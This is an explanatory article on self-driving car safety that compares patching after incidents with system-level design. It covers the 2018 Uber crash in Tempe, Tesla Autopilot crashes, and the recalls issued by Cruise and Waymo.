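# Fixing self-driving cars one accident at a time, or designing the whole system for safety

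## What it means to fix a self-driving car after a crash

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, based on data from cameras and other sensors. Such cars sometimes crash, break traffic laws or drive into places where they should not be. The developer usually responds with incremental patching, which means changing the driving system so that the same failure, or one much like it, does not recur. System-level design means designing the driving system and its operation to handle whole classes of situations, including ones nobody has listed.

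Critics of patching argue that there are too many dangerous situations, each too rare, for a developer to encounter and fix them one by one. A developer can patch a car and also design the whole system for safety. The dispute is over how safe patching can make a car when little of that design work has been done.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The most important distinction after a crash is between levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but a person must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator. Engineers call a system at level 3 or above an automated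 driving system. It performs the entire driving task for a sustained period, though often only under limited conditions. The driverless taxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are in this group.

The possible fixes depend on whether the car has a human driver. After two fatal crashes of Ford cars running BlueCruise, a level 2 system, the NTSB called in March 2026 for changes including better monitoring of the driver's attention. A driverless taxi has no driver to monitor. Test cars, such as the Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, fall in between because the software drives but an employee behind the wheel has the job of intervening.

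### From sensor to brake

Many developers have built their self-driving software as a modular system, so when a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a driverless taxi, separate parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), written from inside Lyft's self-driving division, describes the typical design.

The first stage is perception, in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) send data to neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written instructions. The networks detect an object, classify it as a pedestrian and estimate its position, size and orientation. A detailed stored map shows the fixed surroundings and the traffic rules that apply. The next stage is prediction, in which another network forecasts the pedestrian's path from a few seconds of her observed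 movement. The software uses this forecast to estimate which space she will occupy and how likely a collision is.

In the planning part, as Jain and colleagues found it in 2021, hand-written rules still dominated. The planner searches among possible trajectories for the one with the lowest cost, and engineers decide what counts as a cost. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted sum:

$$J(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\,c_i(\tau)$$

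Here τ is a candidate trajectory, each cᵢ measures one undesirable thing (harsh acceleration, closeness to other road users, a breach of a traffic rule), and each wᵢ is the weight engineers give it. Driving on at the same speed would bring the taxi close to the pedestrian's predicted position, so the closeness term is large. Braking hard makes the closeness term smaller but the harsh acceleration term larger. With sensible weights, braking has the lower total. A controller turns the chosen trajectory into speed and steering signals, and the brakes engage.

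Errors travel down this chain. If the perception networks misclassify the pedestrian, the prediction network may forecast the wrong path, and the planner may then find the best trajectory for a scene that differs from the real one. Dividing the system into parts helps engineers locate the fault, because they can inspect what each part passed to the next and then retrain a network or edit a rule. Jain and colleagues objected to the labour this takes, because each new scenario requires new cost terms and rebalanced weights, and moving to a new city can take person-years of re-tuning. They were arguing for a rival approach, so their account of rule-writing is not neutral.

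The alternative is an end-to-end model, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or commands. It has no separate planning rule for an engineer to edit, so developers mostly have to change the data or the training to change how the car behaves.

### Planned conditions and unplanned situations

Every developer starts by limiting where and when its driving system will operate. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times for which the developer intends the system to work. For example, one service may exclude freeways and another may exclude heavy rain.

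Trouble inside the domain often comes from edge cases, situations that the system's rules or training data cover poorly or not at all. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A person stands with one hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross, and go. But if the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until he turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they combine.

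An edge case can be a common situation. Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction sites. He also holds that every mistake by a self-driving car, except those caused by equipment defects, is by definition an edge case, because the software must have been under-trained for it. That seems too broad for a modular system, where an engineer can write a bad rule for an ordinary situation.

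The long tail is a very large number of situations that are each rare but together occur often enough to matter. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million purchased tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample will almost certainly not include a winner, even though the grand prize is the outcome people care about most. Severe crashes are missing from driving data for the same reason. The comparison leaves out variety, though, because a lottery has one grand prize and a street can produce a dangerous situation in a huge number of ways.

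### The company, the regulator and the investigator

The company can act first. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. InsideEVs, in *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* (2026), quoted Waymo's explanation that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. On 8 June another internal body, the Safety Board, decided on a recall, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

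The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, does not approve self-driving cars before companies put them on public roads. Instead, it uses its power over recalls to obtain changes afterwards, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that a manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The manufacturer's report describes the defect, the risk and the proposed remedy. This duty covers any defect that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash, so it can arise before anyone is harmed.

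If NHTSA suspects a defect that the manufacturer has not reported, it can open a preliminary evaluation, move on to a fuller engineering analysis and eventually order a recall. It seldom needs this process. In 2019, it oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, partly because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal talks.

A software recall of a self-driving car is a formal notice that the car has a safety defect, and the remedy is a software update rather than a trip to a garage. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can install an update without writing to customers. In late 2025 it had to fix cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Every affected car already had the new software by the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on 10 December.

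NHTSA can investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate by opening a recall query, which it aims to finish within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. In November 2026 it opened one into the school-bus update, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

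The NTSB, by contrast, is an independent federal agency that determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent the next one. It cannot order a recall or compel anyone to follow its advice, so a recommendation can achieve little. In 2020, for example, it asked NHTSA to examine how well companies testing automated driving systems had planned for school buses, as part of any evaluation of their safety self-assessments. The NTSB still rated NHTSA's response as unacceptable when it last updated its list of recommendations in April 2026.

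Both agencies can look into the same crash, and both opened investigations after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. States also have power over self-driving car companies because they control permission to operate. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones.

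### What the developer changes

A fix may be a new or changed rule, such as an extra cost term in the planner, or it may be new training data. For example, a developer who learns that it sometimes rains in the desert can train the networks on rain. A fix may also be a change to the map or a limit on where and when the car drives.

Developers often combine these. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and failed to stop completely. The same day, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it notified the regulator in May. For the construction zones, the temporary fix was to restrict freeway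 driving. The later remedy, which Waymo described to NHTSA, included software that recognises the zones better and slows the car when it may be in one, better identification of planned closures, and more use of remote assistance. Remote assistants are people at a distance who advise or direct a driverless car when it asks for help. Waymo began to return to the freeways on 25 June. In November it filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes and stopped freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

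Waymo said that the closed-lane events behind the November recall had involved no collisions or injuries. Many fixes follow events like these, in which nobody died, and a developer that takes them seriously can find problems before they kill anyone. Koopman insists that a dangerous event is a safety problem even when luck prevents harm, which is convincing when thousands of cars run the same software.

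Limiting where the car drives is the crudest of these fixes, but it covers the widest range of situations. Keeping the fleet off freeways avoids every freeway construction zone, including layouts no engineer has imagined, but makes the service less useful. A company can therefore react to one event and still protect against a whole class of similar events. In system-level design, engineers try to identify that class before such an event happens.

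### Fly-fix-fly

In the 1940s, the aviation industry had the same debate about fixing problems one accident at a time. Designers built an aircraft with the best knowledge available, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, then corrected the problem and flew it again. Engineers came to call this method fly-fix-fly. *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, notes that it worked best with aircraft that flew low and slow, and was unsuitable for nuclear weapons or space travel, where even one accident was unacceptable.

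System safety, the discipline that replaced fixing aircraft after each accident, requires engineers to identify hazards and eliminate or control them from the start of design. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) describes a safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter who found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He knew that two other types of aircraft used the same system, so he checked with the people responsible for them. The Air Force quickly banned certain low-level missions until it had corrected the fault.

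The benefit of such work is easier to illustrate with anecdotes than to measure. The handbook compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, while the F-14, whose airframe had such a programme, had 5.77. According to the handbook, this proves nothing, since the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions.

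System safety has always combined patching flaws after accidents with designing for safety. According to the handbook, it grew out of a wish to apply the lessons of accident investigations to new designs, and one of its founding principles is that engineers should learn from past design flaws to keep them from recurring.

In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) brought the old term to self-driving cars. They argue that much road testing amounts to debugging, and that fixing every failure so far does not show that a car is safe. They concede that fly-fix-fly can improve safety, but write that it works best when a rigorously engineered system is "nearly perfect to begin with" and the fixes do not alter the design in ways that could create new hazards. Whether a system meets the first condition depends on how many failures remain undiscovered,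 which cannot be determined from a list of completed repairs. The second is hard to meet when the fix is to retrain a neural network, because retraining can change the car's behaviour in situations unrelated to the original failure.

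## Finding the cause and choosing the fix

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car with the system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data, and an engineer can find several possible causes in them.

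### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | System's classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane | None |
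| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected her about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash, but the software mispredicted her path. It predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that class of object and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the history. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along that lane. The woman was walking across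 the road from the car's left, but the software kept reclassifying her, and each time it treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

Uber had also not designed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

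The software finally placed her in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, and a second set of design choices then determined how the car braked. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, a rate engineers call jerk. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

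The car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. At the maximum braking Uber allowed, and ignoring the time the brakes needed to build up, its stopping distance was

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 7}\approx 27\ \text{metres}$$

Based on the logged speeds, the woman was about 22 metres away. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, but only if it had braked at full force from the first instant.

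A rough calculation from the same speeds suggests that the one-second pause was not the main problem by this stage. If the car had started braking at once but kept the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive an impact at the lower speed, but avoiding the crash would have required a correct prediction several seconds earlier.

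The operator could have prevented it too. She was streaming a video on her phone, looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time.

### How wide to draw the diagnosis

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

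A company that stopped at the first finding would dismiss the operator and remind the others to put their phones away. Uber was already doing this before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors had video of every operator but rarely watched it unless someone reported a problem.

A wider diagnosis draws on research, reviewed by the NTSB, which found that people are very bad at watching for an automated system's failures and get worse as the failures get rarer. On that view, the next operator will stop paying attention too, especially since Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. The fix then has to be a second operator or a device that detects when the operator looks away.

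Engineers have the same choice with the software. If they decide that the perception networks were bad at recognising people pushing bicycles, they can collect pictures of such people and retrain the networks. That should help the next person pushing a bicycle, but it would do little for someone pushing a loaded shopping trolley, whose classification might keep changing in the same way. If they decide instead that the fault was discarding an object's history when its classification changed, one fix covers every object whose classification keeps changing. They could go further and assume that perception and prediction will sometimes fail for reasons nobody has foreseen, in which case the car needs a separate way to brake.

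The Tempe crash involved a common hazard that Uber could have listed in advance. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. But the software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

A team that fixed only the causes of past crashes would also have had no reason to work on how Uber's cars handled pedestrians crossing the road. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, the test car hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the last two, a passing pedestrian vandalised it.

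### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later. By then it had changed the software to allow for pedestrians whose goal was to cross mid-block, and to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified. It had also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and allowed the car to brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe.

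Uber also restored a safeguard it had disabled. Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned both off whenever its own system was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the systems conflicted. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at or just above 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could deal with pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support for Volvo's results by recreating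 the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The changes to staffing and organisation went further than the technical ones. Uber put two people in each car again and added a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and began the drug tests its policy had always required. Before the crash, the head of operations had also been the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber created a separate safety department under someone with that experience, and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

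Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is good evidence that the same crash would not happen again, but weaker evidence about anything else, because Uber ran the simulation itself, already knew the correct response, and tested all the changes together. Since the new software recognised her early, the simulation may hardly have tested what happens when the classification keeps changing. Uber had originally added the pause because of false alarms at 45 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

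### Two crossing trucks in Florida

If an investigation blames only the driver, the fix can leave the hazard in place. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's level 2 system, hit the side of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and passed under the trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that his inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause. It asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention and to prevent drivers from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for.

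Tesla shortened how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before getting a warning, and locked them out of Autopilot if they ignored several warnings. It did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove at nearly 70 mph under the trailer of a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for most of that time. Stricter warnings can do little in so short a time. Tesla told investigators that it had not designed the car's collision warning and automatic braking to respond to crossing traffic.

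The investigators again blamed overreliance on the automation, along with the truck driver's failure to give way. They faulted Tesla for a design that let the driver stop paying attention and for still not limiting where Autopilot could run, and they criticised NHTSA for failing to ensure that manufacturers built in such limits. A limit would have covered both highways, since both had cross traffic and Tesla intended Autopilot for roads without it. The second crash does not prove that the first fix was useless, because the two crashes differed in car model and in many details, and the fix may have kept other drivers alert. Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot's driver monitoring in December 2023.

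### Cruise's three recalls

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had no driver to blame for the San Francisco crash in June 2022 that led to its first recall later that year. One of its cars was turning left across traffic when it predicted that an oncoming car would turn into its path, and it braked hard in the middle of the junction. The oncoming car went straight on and hit it, injuring people in both cars. Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making such turns, changed the prediction software and recalled 80 vehicles.

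In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had predicted the position of the bus's rear section from the movement of its front section, which does not work well for a vehicle that bends in the middle. Cruise corrected the software within days and recalled 300 vehicles.

The third recall, the most instructive, followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's system misclassified the event as a side collision and ran a routine for clearing the road after a crash. The car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after certain collisions.

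The first two faults were wrong predictions about particular kinds of traffic. In the third, a general safety routine, pulling over after a crash, caused much of the harm. The routine is usually sensible, and an engineer designing for whole classes of situations might well include it. But here it depended on the car classifying the crash correctly, just as Uber's path prediction had depended on classifying the pedestrian correctly.

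The repair did not save Cruise's taxi service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about the cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

### Waymo's eight recalls

Waymo has filed the longest series of recalls, and they have grown with its fleet. A recall in February 2024 covered 444 vehicles, while each of the two in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

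| Filed | Trigger | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while another vehicle was towing it at an angle | 444 | Wrong prediction of the towed truck's movement | Software update |
| June 2024 | A car hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley | 672 | Too little weight on avoiding poles, and no hard road edge on the map | Software and map update |
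| May 2025 | Minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Poor avoidance of such barriers | Software release of November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | Car could set off before the bus had finished its stop | Software update |
| May 2026 | A car drove into a flooded road | 3,791 | Car could slow for deep water without stopping on faster roads | Limits by weather and map at first, with a full remedy to follow |
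| June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area | 3,871 | Failure to recognise the zone, or wrong priority for other hazards | Software update, better closure data, more remote assistance |
| November 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November | 4,488 | Car could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
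| November 2026 | A collision at a junction where police were directing traffic | 4,488 | Car could set off after losing sight of the officer | Software update |

The filing dates are a poor guide to how fast Waymo reacted. The recall for gates and chains, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered software older than the 7 November 2024 release, so the repair existed six months before the recall. According to the recall summary *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus*, Waymo finished the school-bus update by 17 November 2025, three weeks before it reported the defect.

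The hand-signal recall also shows that repairs can be slow. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's summary of the filing, reports that on 8 May 2026 an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began installing the update in mid-September and finished in early November, six months after the collision.

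This case resembles Tempe. Uber's system discarded a pedestrian's history when it changed her classification, and the Waymo car acted as if the officer's order had lapsed once it could no longer see him. The public description has too little detail to tell whether the two systems had the same kind of internal fault. But an engineer who diagnosed the Waymo case as a problem with hand signals would choose a narrower fix than one who asked what else the car stops taking into account when its view is blocked.

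### Water on the road

The car that drove into floodwater in April 2026 was on a road in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car recognised the water as potentially impassable but went ahead at reduced speed. Training it on more pictures of floods would therefore have been a poor first fix, since the fault lay in what the car did after recognising the water.

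Waymo's temporary limits kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the event. The permanent remedy was still missing, so NHTSA required an amended report describing it.

The interim limit did not fully work. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo had aimed the limit at faster roads. A limit of this kind depends on how well the company forecasts where water will collect, whereas suspending service in a whole region needs no such forecast.

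### Construction zones, three times in seven months

The freeway case started five weeks before the Bay Area incidents that led to the June recall. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones a total of six times. Waymo told NHTSA that its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its cars' awareness of and response to closures. This response suited the incidents because the closures were planned, and a company can obtain a list of planned closures.

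Information about a planned closure may not be enough if the car treats a gap between two cones as a way round another hazard. Waymo's cars may have done this in the Bay Area on 18 May. This time Waymo diagnosed the problem more broadly. The new software recognised construction zones and slowed the car down, gave the zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and improved the response to emergency vehicles inside them. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and finished on 29 June, six weeks after the incidents.

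AutoSpies reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one case, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban on 11 November and pointed out that the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions, CBS News reported. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle emergency vehicles as well as construction zones, so the regulator has also broadened its view of what needs fixing.

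Waymo said the defect behind the November recall arose in "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times. Each incident may fit that description, but eleven in six weeks suggest that the June software left a substantial part of the problem unsolved. The software could still have helped. Waymo expanded its service in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, as reported in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, so its cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn than in the spring. Nobody can say whether entries into closed lanes became rarer without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period. Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but that rate would not include the closed-lane incidents, because none of them was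 a collision.

### The kinds of fix

The quickest fix in these cases is to limit where or when the car drives. Waymo imposed one such limit on the day of the flood and another the day after the Bay Area incidents. A limit protects widely only if the company knows in advance where the danger will be, which is easy for freeways but hard for floods. Avoiding freeways also makes some trips longer and more expensive, and the replacement route may have its own hazards.

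Changes to maps and closure data are nearly as quick but much narrower. They help only with places and events that someone has recorded, such as the edge of an alley or a planned ramp closure, and not with cones that a road crew put out an hour ago.

A change to the driving software can take days, as with Cruise's bus, or half a year, as with Waymo's hand signals. How much it covers depends on the diagnosis. Uber's decision to keep an object's history applies to every road user, but a correction for articulated buses is mostly limited to them. The side effects of software changes are also the hardest to foresee, because most driving behaviour is a compromise between two dangers, and raising the priority of one hazard lowers the relative priority of others. Uber's pause reduced false alarms but also delayed real braking, and Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes partly because they were avoiding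 something else.

A separate safety layer, such as Volvo's emergency braking, can catch failures in the main software even when nobody has diagnosed them, which makes it the closest of these technical fixes to system-level design. Uber needed months of work with Volvo to make the two companies' systems compatible. Emergency braking also does not prevent mistakes that don't end with an obstacle ahead of the car, such as passing a stopped school bus.

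Companies can also strengthen human supervision by adding a second operator or a camera that watches the driver. These measures are quick to introduce and cover many kinds of failure, but people get tired and complacent, and a commercial driverless taxi can't have an operator on board. Waymo's nearest equivalent was to make more remote assistance available to cars that enter a construction zone, which helps after the mistake has happened.

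Reorganising the company is the slowest fix. Uber expected to need four to five years to put in place a full safety management system, a set of formal procedures for finding risks and checking that the controls on them work. In principle this fix has the broadest effect, since a safety department with real authority might have questioned the lack of provision for jaywalkers before anyone died. Its effect is also the hardest to test, because Uber could not rerun the Tempe crash to see whether a better safety department would have prevented it.

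### One rule for every death?

Deaths prompted few of the fixes described here, though one blunt argument against patching is that companies add a rule after each fatal accident. Waymo's eight recalls and Cruise's three all followed events in which nobody died, and several involved no collision. The fatal cases involved one Uber car and two Teslas, all with a person in the driver's seat. This count covers only well-documented cases and leaves out routine software releases, in which developers presumably fix many more problems without filing a recall.

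The word "rule" is hardly more accurate. Uber made seven changes to how its cars drove, including the lower test speed. Only the addition of mid-block crossing as a possible pedestrian goal looks like a rule written for the Tempe crash, though it applies to every pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk. Waymo's instruction to slow down in a possible construction zone may also be a rule. Waymo's recall papers describe what the cars now do differently but seldom specify whether engineers wrote a rule or retrained a network, so an outsider cannot count the rules exactly.

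The criticism is much stronger if it is about incidents instead of deaths. Every Waymo recall addressed something its cars had already done on public roads. Within seven months, the company tried closure data, then new software, then stopped freeway driving completely. Each step came after another group of its cars drove into closed lanes.

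## Checking whether the fix worked

Outsiders can check Waymo's fix for school buses more easily than its fix for construction zones. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers must stop and wait. In 2024 the school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who don't, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district could therefore count violations before and after Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to make its cars wait.

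### Atlanta and Austin

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars driving past stopped buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). One of them, on 22 September, started the federal investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway, its lights and stop sign were not visible, and the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

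NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October based on one media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between the first day of school on 19 August and 14 November. The Austin Independent School District (ISD) put the rate at 1.5 a week in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one case a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove on. Waymo refused the district's demand that it stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

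### The cause Waymo reported

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the road. Waymo told NHTSA that this feature was not new. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified cars as blocking a vehicle when they should have stayed put.

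Waymo found the first known case, which it dated to 22 September, through its own monitoring. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often, and traced the cause. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it included other improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses.

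On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix, whether it planned a recall, and whether it would stop driving at the times the district had named (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed it eight days later as recall 25E084.

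Press reports disagree about how many cars the recall covered. Waymo's filing gives 3,067, which is the number to use for the original update. The figure of 2,895 comes from the recall query that NHTSA opened in November 2026, but RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) also applied it to the original update. Waymo may have retired some cars in the eleven months between, or corrected its count.

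The dates of the Atlanta incidents are a more serious puzzle, because software released in August cannot have made a car pass a bus in May. Waymo's filing therefore implies that the earlier incidents had some other cause. Waymo tied just 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, while Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations between them by then. Some of those violations may never have led to a citation, but the defect appears to explain only about half of the known cases.

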